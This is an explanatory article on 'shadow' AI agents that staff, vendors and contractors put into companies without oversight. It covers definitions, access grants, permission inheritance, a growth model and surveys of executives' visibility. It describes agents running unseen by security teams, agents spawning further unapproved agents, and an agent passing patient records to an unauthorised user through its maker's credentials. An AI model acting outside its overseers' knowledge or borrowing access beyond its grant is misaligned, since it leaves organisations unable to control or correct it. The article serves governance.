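# Shadow AI agents in companies: what executives can see of agents built by staff and outside contractors

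## What is a shadow AI agent?

A shadow AI agent is an AI agent that runs in an organisation without the knowledge or approval of the people responsible for overseeing it. An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. The name comes from "shadow IT", which information-systems researchers have used for more than a decade to describe technology that staff adopt without going through the IT department. Shadow agents matter to executives because they can spend money or change records in the company's name without appearing on any list that someone in charge reads.

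Suppose a developer at a mid-sized online retailer gets tired of watching colleagues work through refund requests by hand, so she spends a weekend writing a script of about eighty lines. Every ten minutes, the script collects new customer tickets, sends each one to a commercial language model and, if the output indicates that a refund is due, issues it through the company's payments provider. The queue shrinks, and after a month nobody on the support team thinks of the script as an experiment any more. The head of security has never heard of it, and neither has the finance director, who is responsible for the money it pays out. The developer did not hide the script, but nobody asked her about it.

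### What makes the script an agent

Software marketing uses the word "agent" loosely. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, November 2026), which also presents a detector for Windows laptops, gives a three-part test for whether a program is an agent. The program must reach a language model, either over the internet or on the same machine; run a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and have tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, a browser or a connection to another service.

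The refund script passes the test. Suppose a customer submits a ticket complaining of being charged twice for one order. The script sends the model the ticket's text and a list of functions the script can run: look up payments, issue a refund, and write to the customer. The model returns a short piece of structured text naming the lookup function and the order number. The script runs the lookup and sends the model the result, which shows two charges of £40 a minute apart. The model then names the refund function, and the script refunds £40. In the next round, the script emails the customer. The model's output then marks the ticket as finished, and the loop stops. The model only produces text, which the script's code treats as instructions, so the model never accesses the payments system itself.

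When a support worker pastes the complaint from the same ticket into a chatbot, it replies that the customer seems to have paid twice and drafts an apology. The worker then opens the payments system, checks the order and issues the refund. As Canale and Soulis put it, "A chatbot answers; an agent acts". The chatbot and the agent may well use the same model and be just as likely to misread the complaint, but with the chatbot, the worker can catch the mistake before issuing a refund.

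A commercial coding assistant and a home-made script both pass the test, which doesn't depend on size or polish. An agent that waits for a human to confirm every refund also passes, because it still runs in a loop and uses tools.

The US standards institute NIST draws the boundary in a slightly different place. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the institute, describe agents as systems capable of making decisions and taking action "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". They leave out systems that rely only on a model and its training data. They also leave out retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents for the model to draw on in its answer. The trouble with this wording is that "limited" is a matter of degree, and two managers could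 look at the refund script and disagree. The three-part test asks about components, which somebody can go and look for, and that makes it the better one for finding software nobody has listed. (The institute's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now writes "SI agents", for "super intelligence", and keeps nearly the same definition.)

### From shadow IT to shadow AI

The most quoted definition of shadow IT comes from Silic and Back (2014), and Canale and Soulis adopt it. It covers any hardware, software or other solution that employees use inside the organisation without formal approval from the IT department. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), a review of 107 scholarly works, instead defines shadow IT by its covertness, as technology that business units create or use without the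 IT department's alignment or awareness. The review contrasts this with business-managed IT, which a business unit runs openly and in agreement with the IT department. Under this definition, the fact that a marketing team manages its own database does not by itself make the database shadow IT.

The two definitions differ on systems that the IT department knows about but has never formally approved, such as an agent that a manager has noticed and decided to tolerate. Silic and Back's definition counts such a system as shadow IT. Under Klotz and colleagues' definition, it is hard to classify because it is no longer hidden but not yet agreed.

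Most definitions of shadow AI are definitions of shadow IT with "IT" replaced by "AI". In 2025, Silic and two co-authors defined it as "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) also include unmonitored use, and they single out employees who work through personal accounts, which the company's identity and security systems do not cover. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, a study of physicians' free-text answers, found that doctors used unauthorised tools for clinical decisions and paperwork, mainly because they lacked approved ones.

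All of these describe something a person does, but an agent can keep running after that person has closed the laptop or left the company. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) has a definition that fits the refund script better. It defines shadow AI as AI systems that teams put into live use without the knowledge or formal approval of the security, compliance or governance staff who should oversee them.

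A person using an AI tool is different from a running system, which affects how much existing research can show about agents. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one of the organisations reported shadow AI, and one interviewee admitted to having used it to prepare a technical report. However, the interviewees described people typing into public chatbots and reading the replies, and the researchers found no evidence of agents. These cautious, heavily regulated firms may not have had agents, or they may have had agents that their leaders could not see. Interviews with senior staff cannot establish which is true, and in either case a figure for shadow AI is not a count of shadow agents.

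"Shadow deployment" is unrelated to shadow AI agents, though a search for one term turns up the other. It is a software testing method in which engineers send a copy of live traffic to a new system and log its output for comparison, without sending that output to customers. Engineers usually do this on purpose and with everyone's knowledge.

### Keys, grants and connections

An agent can do only what its access allows, so most questions about a shadow agent concern what access it has and who granted it. Five terms are enough to discuss these questions.

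Programs exchange requests through application programming interfaces, or APIs, each a set of requests that one program accepts from another. Dartmouth's *Managing API Keys*, a guide for non-technical staff, compares an **API key** to a password that one system uses to prove its identity to another, and notes that the key usually belongs to an application rather than a person. The refund script uses two keys, one for the model and one for the payments provider. The payments provider cannot tell from the key alone whether the script, a colleague or a thief sent a request. Dartmouth advises that every key have an owner, the least access it needs, and a replacement about every 90 days, but the developer's keys have none of these. According to Bandara and colleagues, developers also reach model providers through personal keys, in which case the account that records the usage may not belong to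 the company.

An **OAuth grant** gives an application access to a person's data without giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to reach photos she keeps on a sharing site. She logs in to a server that the sharing site trusts and, once there, approves the request. That server then issues the printing service an access token, a string of characters that represents permission with a set scope and lifetime. It may also issue a refresh token, which the service can use to get new access tokens when old ones expire, so access can continue after she has forgotten approving it. In the invented case, the developer clicks "allow" once and the script can read the support team's mailbox from then on. The exchange involves the person who controls the data, the application, the server that holds the data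 and the server that issues tokens. A company can also require an administrator's consent, but the standard does not.

A **service account** is an account for a program. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* explains that an application signed in with one can access everything the account can. It also warns that customers may lose track of what each account is for as they accumulate more of them. Suppose the developer runs her script under an account that a colleague once made for a monthly sales report. The logs will then show the sales-report account reading customer records, which will look like the sales report to anyone skimming them. Permission inheritance is when an agent instead uses the access rights of the person who created or runs it.

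An **MCP server** is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released in November 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that every new data source previously needed its own custom connection. With the protocol, any compatible agent can use the same server to reach a ticket system, for example. Despite the name, many of these servers are small programs that the agent starts on an employee's own laptop, where they run with that employee's permissions. Business staff may never see the term, because Anthropic calls an MCP server added to Claude a "connector".

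A **low-code platform**, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, lets people who do not program build software, including agents. The user typically describes the task in ordinary language, picks the event that should start it, and chooses connections to email, files or a customer database from a menu. The platform handles the keys and tokens for these connections, so the person building the agent may never learn that the agent has them.

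### Approval and understanding

"Approved" means only that an agent has passed the organisation's review. Leaders understand an agent when they can say what it is for, which systems it can change, whose access it uses and who can switch it off. An agent can meet either condition without the other, as four invented versions of the refund agent show, although people tend to talk as though approved agents were understood.

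| | Leaders understand it | Leaders do not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | Security reviewed the agent. The finance director knows that it pays out up to £50 unaided, under its own service account, and that the head of support can stop it. | The review form said "drafts replies to tickets", and the committee passed it. The agent also holds a payments key, which nobody at the meeting asked about. |
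| **Not approved** | The finance director knows about the script and its £50 limit, and lets it run because the review queue is five months long. | The developer's weekend script, as it stood at the start. |

Both agents in the bottom row are shadow AI agents, but the tolerated one is a much smaller problem because someone with authority knows where it is and could quickly shut it down. Reviewers who follow others' judgment worry least about the agent at the top right, but they should probably worry more. A search for unlisted agents will miss it because it appears in the company's records, and people are less likely to check it again because it has been approved.

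Agents also move between these categories without anyone deciding that they should. A company might approve a vendor's reply-drafting agent, fully understanding what it does, and six months later an update might let the agent issue refunds. The agent would still be approved, but the company would no longer fully understand what it can do. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found a version of this in their interviews, where AI features embedded in existing products introduced risks that nobody had assessed. They called it "unassessed capability expansion".

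### Who builds them

A typical company has four kinds of agent builder. Developers write agents as scripts, which, as Canale and Soulis point out, have no product name, installer or publisher's signature to identify them. Business staff in sales, finance or personnel assemble agents on low-code platforms. Software vendors add agents to products that the company already pays for. Contractors build agents inside a client's systems while working on larger projects. An integrator is an outside firm that a company hires to design, build or connect agents.

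Contractors get the least attention in the research. Canale and Soulis describe an employee who installs a tool, a builder who is a developer or analyst, a user who deliberately hides an agent, and the agent itself, but no outside firm. IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices*, a practitioner handbook, lists contractors and consultants among the people who use shadow AI, but this is weak evidence of how often they do.

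Agents are deliberately included among those actors. A coding agent with its user's permissions can install packages, start MCP servers and schedule new scripts, some of which may also call a model. Canale and Soulis argue that unapproved software could therefore multiply faster than a company retires it, though they know of no measurement of how often agents create other agents without human involvement.

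## How do agents go live without leaders understanding them?

Most companies already have reviews that ought to catch an agent before it starts work. Buyers check new suppliers, engineers check each other's code before a release, and the owner of a system decides who may log in to it. These reviews begin when somebody asks for a budget, a release date, or a login. People who build agents often already have everything the agent needs, so they never make a request that would start a review.

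*The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), an article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists plugins, no-code workflows, feature toggles in rented software and quick internal scripts among the ways an agent can enter a company without formal procurement. Each of the three internal routes described here starts with someone doing something the company permits. Outside contractors can use the same routes, though this brings additional complications.

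### A developer's prototype becomes a scheduled job

Suppose another developer at the online retailer spends part of every morning on orders that got stuck overnight. He opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and has it read the error log, look up the stuck orders in the warehouse system and draft a message to the warehouse. The company already pays for Claude Code, so this doesn't trigger the purchasing and security check that a new supplier would normally go through. Even when the supplier is new, the check is easy to miss because, as Bandara and colleagues point out, a single API request is enough to start using another company's model.

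After two weeks the prompt works well and the warehouse relies on the message. Normally, a second engineer would now review the code and someone would agree a release date. But the developer hasn't released anything and has only a saved paragraph of English. Bandara and colleagues describe the same thing happening in bigger projects, where prototypes built with LangChain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software, become live features without a security review or an entry in any register. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how common this is.

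The developer then schedules the agent. An unattended job used to need a server, an account to run under and perhaps a firewall change, and an operations engineer handling one of those requests might have asked what the job was for. Anthropic's guide to scheduled tasks, as it stood in November 2026, describes a setup that needs few of those requests. The developer types a short command with a description such as "every weekday at 7am" and answers some follow-up questions. The task then runs on Anthropic's machines, even when his laptop is closed. By default it includes all his connectors, which Claude can use to write as well as read. The connectors reach their services through Anthropic's servers, so nobody has to change the task's list of permitted network addresses. He doesn't choose a permission mode either, although some runs can still stop and wait for him.

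The remaining check is the periodic access review, in which managers go through a list of accounts and remove the ones nobody needs. The task wouldn't appear on that list because it runs under the developer's individual Claude account. Its messages and code changes appear under his name, so a manager reading the logs would take its seven o'clock activity for the developer's own work. The run history wouldn't help the manager much either, because "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure, and the work may be unfinished.

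The owner of a company subscription can turn off scheduled tasks for every member, which also stops existing tasks. This control is blunt, and it helps only an owner who knows that the feature exists and how members are using it.

### A business user shares a low-code agent

A manager in the retailer's personnel department wants an agent that answers questions about leave. She opens Agent Builder, a simple tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, describes the task in ordinary language, attaches the staff handbook and presses "Create". Requests for new internal software normally go to the IT department, which asks who needs it and what data it will use. She makes no request because her existing licence includes the tool.

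An agent like hers, which only answers from documents, fails the three-part test that Canale and Soulis use. If she rebuilt it in Copilot Studio with a tool that changes leave records, it would pass. The two kinds of agent can go wrong in different ways, but they are about equally easy to share.

The manager's agent starts out private. Sharing it with a team that will depend on it would normally call for an IT review, but a comparison Microsoft published for Agent Builder in May 2026 lists the review for shared agents as "None". Administrators review only the agents that makers submit to the company's catalogue. By default, according to Microsoft's sharing guide, every user may share agents with the whole organisation by link. An administrator can restrict new sharing, but agents already shared stay accessible. When the manager edits her shared agent, colleagues get the new version as soon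 as she publishes it.

A conscientious manager would submit the agent to the catalogue, an option Microsoft added to Agent Builder in the second half of May 2026, according to the rollout plan in its *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder*. However, Topedia's *From Agent Builder to the Agent Store* (2026), a practitioner's walk-through, found that administrators receive no notification when somebody submits an agent. They won't know a submission is waiting unless the company sets up its own channel, such as a service ticket. Meanwhile, the manager can share the agent by link immediately.

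Foundry, Microsoft's platform for professional developers, has a similar gap. According to Microsoft's instructions as of April 2026, an agent published to "Just you" needed no administrator's approval, and its maker could share it with others by sending a link.

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an agent that went live with "No alert. No review." Someone on a support team builds a help-desk agent, connects it to a company database through an MCP tool, and decides that users need not sign in because the agent is only for internal use. That agent has more than half of the ten common misconfigurations Microsoft lists. Copilot Studio does warn about switching off sign-in, both during building and at publishing, but the warning goes to the person who has just decided to switch it off. Microsoft says readers might be surprised how often such agents exist, but gives no figure. It also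 promotes its own security product as the way to find them.

### A vendor switches on an agent in software already bought

The retailer bought its office software years ago. Buyers compared prices, lawyers read the contract and the security team sent the vendor a questionnaire, but they were assessing a product that stored documents and carried messages. If the vendor adds an agent, somebody ought to assess the product again, but usually nothing prompts them to because there is no new supplier or extra invoice to sign. The vendor posts a notice to the IT administrators, and the feature appears in the software.

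In mid-2025 Microsoft added more agents to the app stores in Teams, Microsoft 365 and Outlook. Microsoft said in its notice that agents relying only on instructions and public websites were already available by default, subject to each company's store settings. Administrators who had chosen those settings with ordinary apps in mind had therefore also made a decision about agents, probably without knowing it.

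A vendor can also change a feature that employees have already set up. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* told developers that the tasks they had set with the schedule command were now "scheduled routines", a new feature that outside software could also trigger. By November 2026 Anthropic had renamed routines "scheduled tasks", though the old name still appears in places, so a company that had approved "routines" would have to know that the two are the same. In July 2026 Microsoft was developing a feature for sharing autonomous agents with ordinary users, when previously only makers could use and manage them (Microsoft, 2026). A company that had accepted such agents expecting only a few specialists to run them would need to reconsider.

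Vendors deliver controls in the same way. Microsoft planned to give administrators a page, starting in July 2026, for handling employees' requests for Microsoft-built agents, including agents that the company's settings had made unavailable. The page arrives automatically and needs no setup. This is an improvement, but a company can end up with an approval process that nobody has agreed to run. The notice goes to IT administrators, who can tell whether a feature fits the company's settings but are less able to judge whether the finance team should let software amend invoices. The Australian infrastructure operators whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed had met the same problem in products they already used.

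### Permission inheritance

In each of these cases, the agent works with access that somebody already had. This is permission inheritance, and it is probably the main reason the agent doesn't trigger an approval. Access reviews depend on requests, and nobody makes one when an agent uses its maker's access.

When makers add a tool that connects a Copilot Studio agent to another service, they may sign in to that service with their own credentials. Microsoft says the agent then "uses the maker's credentials, not the end user's credentials". *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), a study from the governance-software firm Credo AI, includes a healthcare practitioner's account of what this can do to patient data. The details in the example below are invented, but the mechanism is the one the practitioner described.

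1. Priya, an analyst at a hospital, once asked for access to patient records. The privacy office looked at her job and agreed.
2. She builds an agent that answers questions about bed use, connects it to the records system and signs in as herself. The platform stores the connection. The privacy office hears nothing, because Priya has no more access than before.
3. She shares the agent with Tom, who plans the porters' shifts and has no clearance for patient data. Sharing an agent is an ordinary thing to do and needs no approval.
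4. Tom types, "Who on ward 6 will need a wheelchair tomorrow?" The agent sends a query through Priya's connection. The records system confirms that Priya may read the records and returns names, dates of birth and diagnoses, which the agent passes on to Tom.
5. The system's log records a query by Priya.

The software correctly confirmed that Tom may use the agent and that Priya may read the records, but it never checked whether Tom may read the records. If he had applied for his own login, the privacy office would have refused him, and the refusal would be on file.

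If the agent instead used the credentials of whoever is asking, Tom would be asked to sign in to the records system and be denied access. Microsoft's agents already work this way with documents in SharePoint, the company's file-sharing service, and leave out of their replies any source the user isn't allowed to open. But Priya could still bypass the credentials setting by exporting the records to a spreadsheet and uploading it to the agent. The contents would then be available to anyone chatting with it, "regardless of file permissions or access controls", according to Microsoft's *Use uploaded files with generative answers nodes*. The upload feature doesn't accept encrypted files, so a password on the spreadsheet would have stopped her, but a plain export has no password.

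How likely makers are to share their own access through an agent depends partly on the default settings, which vary. Copilot Studio lets agents use either the maker's credentials or the end user's, unless an administrator restricts this. Microsoft says that tools use the end user's credentials by default and that makers who change this see a warning, but it also says that certain tools default to the maker's credentials. Some makers change the setting on purpose. On a Microsoft forum in January 2026, Duffy (2026) explained that his team had no access to ServiceNow, a system for handling workplace requests, and that he wanted the agent to use his. He later posted his solution, which was to change one field in the tool's settings. His access was read-only and his reason was sensible. Nothing in the exchange suggests that he was evading a rule, and he saw the problem as a technical fault that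 he had fixed.

Administrators can forbid agents from using their makers' credentials, but Microsoft warns that agents that run on a schedule will then fail, because no user is present to sign in. Microsoft scheduled general release of this control for 25 August 2026, switched off by default. A more selective control, which would stop makers from sharing agents that depend on unsafe identities such as the makers' own credentials, was still in development in July 2026, according to Microsoft (2026).

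The alternative is to give the agent its own identity, which Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* suggests for connections that support it. Someone then has to create the account and decide what it is allowed to access, so the agent again needs an access request, a step that inheritance had removed. This alone doesn't solve Tom's case, because if the new account can read every patient record, so can everyone who uses the agent. The privacy office would have to consider the agent's users as well as its purpose.

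### Approved and still not understood

A company can end up with an agent that nobody understands even when reviewers do their work properly, because they examine the agent once and its makers keep changing it. For an agent submitted to the company's catalogue, Microsoft's list of what administrators review includes the name and short description, capabilities, knowledge sources, sensitivity label and information about the developer. This covers the agent and its data fairly well, but only as they are on the day of the review.

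Suppose the leave agent passes such a review in January. In March its maker adds an instruction to approve requests of up to three days, using a tool that can update leave records. In May she connects it to the payroll system through an MCP server copied from another team's agent. In July she links it to an IT department agent that closes the accounts of people who have left the company. The leave agent can now change someone's pay and start the process that locks them out of their email, but its entry in the register still reads "answers questions about leave".

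Whether anyone reviews an agent again after approving it depends on the product. Microsoft's online guidance for publishing Copilot Studio agents in Teams, as of July 2025, required fresh approval when a maker changed the agent's listing, such as its icon or description. Makers could change the agent's content, which on that wording included its instructions, as often as they liked without approval. The catalogue for Agent Builder, introduced in 2026, is stricter because users who installed the approved version keep it until an administrator accepts the update. But the maker's separately shared copy changes at once, so two colleagues may be using different agents with the same name.

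Added tools are also hard to track. According to Microsoft's February article, MCP tools may be active by default, move from one agent to another when makers copy them, and stay connected after they are no longer needed. Links between agents are even harder to track. Each team may have approved its own agent for good reasons without anyone approving the combination. Practitioners in the Credo AI study feared chains that ran through a supplier's agent to companies they had never heard of. To understand the leave agent in July, a reviewer would also have to read the IT department's agent and whatever it connects to.

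### How unapproved tools could multiply

If agents can enter a company without review, their number depends on how fast people make them and how fast the company gets rid of them. Canale and Soulis argue that agents change the first rate in two ways. First, they make small tools nearly free to build. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 McKinsey survey, as reported in the trade press, in which almost one in three respondents worked for an organisation that had passed up a software purchase because coding agents could produce the same thing in-house. Second, agents create unapproved artefacts of their own, such as scripts and MCP servers, some of which are also agents.

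Their model puts this into one equation, which gives next month's stock of unapproved artefacts from this month's:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

- X(t) is the number of unapproved artefacts in month t.
- δ (delta) is the share of them that disappears each month, because the company finds and removes them or because people abandon them.
- φ (phi) is the fraction of the artefacts that are agentic, meaning that they can create more artefacts without a person.
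- σ (sigma) is the number of new artefacts that each agentic one creates in a month.
- ρ (rho) is the number of artefacts that each employee with an unapproved agent creates in a month.
- A(t) is the number of employees using an unapproved agent in month t.

The stock therefore adds to itself at the rate σφ. If one artefact in five is agentic and each of those creates a new one every two months, σφ is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 per month. The outcome depends on whether this is larger or smaller than δ.

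The table shows one month at a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, all of whom use unapproved agents, with ρ = 0.5 and σφ = 0.10. The company already has 10,000 artefacts, and the table compares two rates at which artefacts are retired.

| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Retired | 500 | 1,500 |
| Created by agentic artefacts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
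| Created by employees with their agents | 500 | 500 |
| Artefacts at the end | 11,000 | 10,000 |

At δ = 0.15, additions and removals cancel out and the stock stays at 10 artefacts per employee. It would settle there from any starting point, because ρ/(δ − σφ) = 0.5/0.05 = 10. At δ = 0.05, the existing stock is multiplied by 1 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 1.05 each month. Growth in the month shown is faster than 5% because the 500 artefacts employees contribute are still a noticeable addition. As the stock gets larger, those 500 matter less and growth slows towards 5% a month, which doubles the stock roughly every 14 months.

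Canale and Soulis state that these numbers are illustrative, and they don't claim that any organisation is above the threshold. The model is also linear, so it produces exponential growth once σφ exceeds δ, whereas a real company would run into limits on computing budgets and on the number of tasks worth automating. The biggest gap is that nobody is known to have measured σ. Canale and Soulis do give figures showing that tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of agents' MCP usage in little more than a year, but an agent that sends an email or edits a file hasn't created another agent.

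Another difficulty is that δ counts abandoned artefacts as gone. A script that nobody runs may be harmless, but Microsoft warns that a published agent can still be called after people stop using it, and it may still hold its maker's access. So the stock that matters for security could be larger than X.

The model is worth taking seriously even if agents don't build other agents. If σφ is zero, so that only people create artefacts, and δ stays at 0.05, the stock still settles at 0.5/0.05, or 10 per employee. Easier building alone therefore produces ten times the level that Canale and Soulis assume for older shadow IT. A company could estimate its own ρ, the rate at which employees build artefacts, by asking a few dozen of them what they built last month.

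## How many unknown agents are there, and do executives see them?

Most published figures on unknown agents come from surveys in which one person answers for a whole company. Surveys are poorly suited to counting agents that the company has missed, but they can show how often companies find agents they had overlooked and how confident their leaders are that few remain. A few security firms also publish counts from real machines and code. These counts don't rely on people's guesses, but they don't show whether anyone had approved the software.

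### The Cloud Security Alliance survey

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) is the survey that deals most directly with unknown agents. The Alliance collected 418 responses online in January 2026 from IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes and locations. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and co-wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

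Of the respondents, 68% said they were highly confident in their visibility into AI agents. Yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% of all respondents said this had happened more than once.

Organisations most often found the agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), where the retailer's refund script would be. They also found them in language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%), rented software with built-in automation (40%), and workflows created by developers (40%). The shares add up to more than 100% because some organisations found agents in several places. Companies also run approved agents in these places, so a security team can't limit its search to neglected systems.

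The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) said in the headline announcing the results that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". The respondents had reported finding previously unknown agents, and none of them could say how many others remained. The finding may also cover more than agents. Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article for Token Security, describes it as the discovery of an agent or "autonomous workflow" created without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams. Some of those workflows might fail the three-part test for an agent because no language model chooses their actions.

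### Why the two answers conflict less than they seem to

Token Security presents the 68% and the 82% as a contradiction. The two figures add up to 150%, so if both cover all 418 respondents, at least half of the respondents gave both answers. With so many people giving both, most of them probably weren't contradicting themselves.

A distinction from the Cloud Security Alliance explains how both answers can be true. **Operational visibility** means a reasonable sense of what is running, enough to fix faults and manage agents day to day. **Assurance-grade oversight** means justified confidence that all agents, authorised or not, are identified, limited in scope and subject to control.

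Suppose the retailer has 60 agents and its head of security knows about 55 of them. When one breaks, she usually knows whom to call. Over the past year, her team has found three agents that nobody had told them about, including the refund script. On a questionnaire, she could honestly say both that she has high visibility and that she has discovered an unknown agent. But she can't show that her list of 55 agents is complete.

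Those last five agents matter because a company can't set limits for an agent it doesn't know about. Many companies let agents act freely within set limits and bring in a human when the risk rises, for example when a refund exceeds £50. The five missing agents have no such limits and nobody to approve exceptions, so a company that knows about 92% of its agents does not necessarily control 92% of the risk.

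Finding an unknown agent can be a good sign, because a company that searches every month will find more of them than one that never looks. Companies that never look will be among the 18% with nothing to report. A team that found an agent in March and then bought better tools could also have had good reason for confidence by the following January.

Still, respondents are probably more confident than their monitoring justifies. In the same survey, 59% of organisations monitored their agents only periodically, and according to Simko, 16% monitored them continuously in real time. With quarterly checks, an agent built the day after one check can run unnoticed for three months. According to Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the firm's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, finds that many security leaders first say they have visibility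 but change their answer as the conversation goes on. They can see the agents their company approved but may be missing coding agents on laptops and automations that employees built. Apelblat has a product to sell to these leaders, but his account fits where respondents found their unknown agents.

Another explanation is that people answer a question about visibility by thinking of their procedures. Randolph Barr, security chief at the software firm Cequence Security, made this point in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*. He was discussing a different survey, which reported 94% confidence but a figure of 33% for agents given only the access they needed. In his experience, such confidence "is usually measuring compliance, not cyber". Leaders assume their company is secure because it has a policy and people follow the workflow.

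### Confidence depends on who answers

WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) gives the clearest comparison between ranks. WitnessAI, which sells AI security software, hired the Harris Poll to survey 300 senior US executives between 11 May and 1 June 2026. Of the 100 C-suite leaders, 68% were fully confident in their visibility into the AI tools, models and agents accessing company data, compared with 46% of the 200 vice presidents. If both groups had been random samples, the true gap would probably be between 10 and 34 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

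WitnessAI infers that vice presidents are closer to the deployments and see more of the gaps. That is plausible, but the sample included people responsible for finance and compliance as well as technology. A vice president for finance may doubt her visibility into AI tools simply because watching them isn't her job. The poll also didn't compare anyone's confidence with a count of agents, so it shows that the two ranks disagree but not which is right.

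The respondents most often named IT and infrastructure as a place where unsanctioned AI use occurs (47%), compared with 34% for sales and business development. WitnessAI concludes that the department most responsible for the rules is also the most likely to break them. But IT may equally be the department where executives can best see what people do.

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries. The research firm Apprize360 ran the survey in March 2026 for Okta, which sells software that manages logins and access. Among the executives, 90% were confident in their visibility into the AI tools in use. Among the workers, 52% had at some point used an AI tool for work without explicit approval, and 24% did so regularly.

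The two results that Okta calls an executive blind spot measure different things. An executive can know that staff use unapproved tools, so high visibility and widespread unapproved use can occur together. The 52% includes workers who tried an unapproved chatbot once, two years ago. Every worker in the sample had also worked with AI in the previous three months, which makes unapproved use more likely than among office staff in general. Most importantly, Okta asked about AI tools, which include chatbots and writing assistants, so its result can't be used as a count of agents. Nor can a finding by the security firm Reco, which also covers AI tools and is reported in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026).

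If executives' confidence reflected what their staff were doing, it should be lower in countries where unapproved use is higher. In Australia, 94% of executives were confident and nearly 60% of workers had used unapproved tools, while in Canada the figures were 82% and 50%. French and German workers reported much less unapproved use, at 31% and 32%, but each of those countries supplied only about 78 respondents, including executives. The groups are too small to rule out the expected pattern, but the figures show no sign of it.

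### People who answer "don't know"

AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 750 people directly responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, ran the study with Osterman Research. Of the respondents, 21.1% did not know whether people in their organisation were using unsanctioned tools to create AI agents. About three-quarters were very or extremely confident that they could detect shadow agents. These could be two separate groups, so the figures do not necessarily contradict each other.

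For generative AI tools in general, the share of respondents who didn't know rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026, according to Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026). AvePoint describes this as collapsing observability. It could also mean that some managers who would once have wrongly answered "no" have learned enough to realize they don't know. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

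In a survey for the backup firm Veeam across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 67% of organisations reported that employees were creating autonomous AI workflows that IT could not fully track. Gibson (2026), in *Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis*, puts the figure for Germany at 79%. Because of the word "fully", the statement would be true of an IT department that tracks nine workflows in ten as well as one that tracks none.

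### Percentages of an unknown total

*The Invisible Enterprise AI Jungle* (Nokod, 2026), a survey of 200 security chiefs, found that security teams could see only 44% of the apps, agents and automations that business users had built. Nokod sells security for this kind of software.

A security chief can say that her list covers 44% of the total only if she knows how many items are missing from it. If she had found those items in a search, they would be on the list, so the 44% is presumably an average of informed guesses. It shows that these 200 security chiefs think they are missing more than half, which is striking, but it doesn't measure how much they are missing. The figure also combines agents with ordinary apps and automations, many of which contain no language model.

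Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 750 chief technology officers and technology vice presidents. It estimates that large US and UK firms run 3 million agents, of which 47%, or about 1.5 million, are neither actively monitored nor secured. The totals must be extrapolations, because 750 people cannot have counted 3 million agents. The 47% describes known agents, since respondents have to know that an agent exists to report that it is unmonitored. Any unknown agents would be in addition to these.

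The same reasoning applies to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Zenity, another seller of agent security, paid for the survey. In it, 54% of organisations reported having between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Respondents knew enough about these agents to estimate their number, though only within a very wide range. Ownership was often less clear, with only 15% of respondents saying that at least 76% of their agents had a defined owner.

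### How many companies keep a list

Asking whether a company keeps a list of its agents is more promising, since people can answer from fact. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025, in a survey paid for by Strata Identity, which sells identity software. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry or inventory of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 32% relied on records that were not updated in real time, 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure.

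Where companies keep these records affects what can appear in them. The most common place was a custom or standalone database (60%), which lists an agent only if somebody enters it. Companies also used their identity provider (42%), the system that handles logins. An agent with its own account would show up there, but one that inherits its maker's access would appear as its maker.

About eight months later, 18% of organisations using or piloting agents told WitnessAI that security had formally inventoried and approved all of them. The two figures are close, but they describe different things, because a company can have a live registry with agents missing from it, or a complete inventory in a spreadsheet updated once a quarter. Respondents can also only count the agents their company knows about, so even the 18% may include companies with shadow agents.

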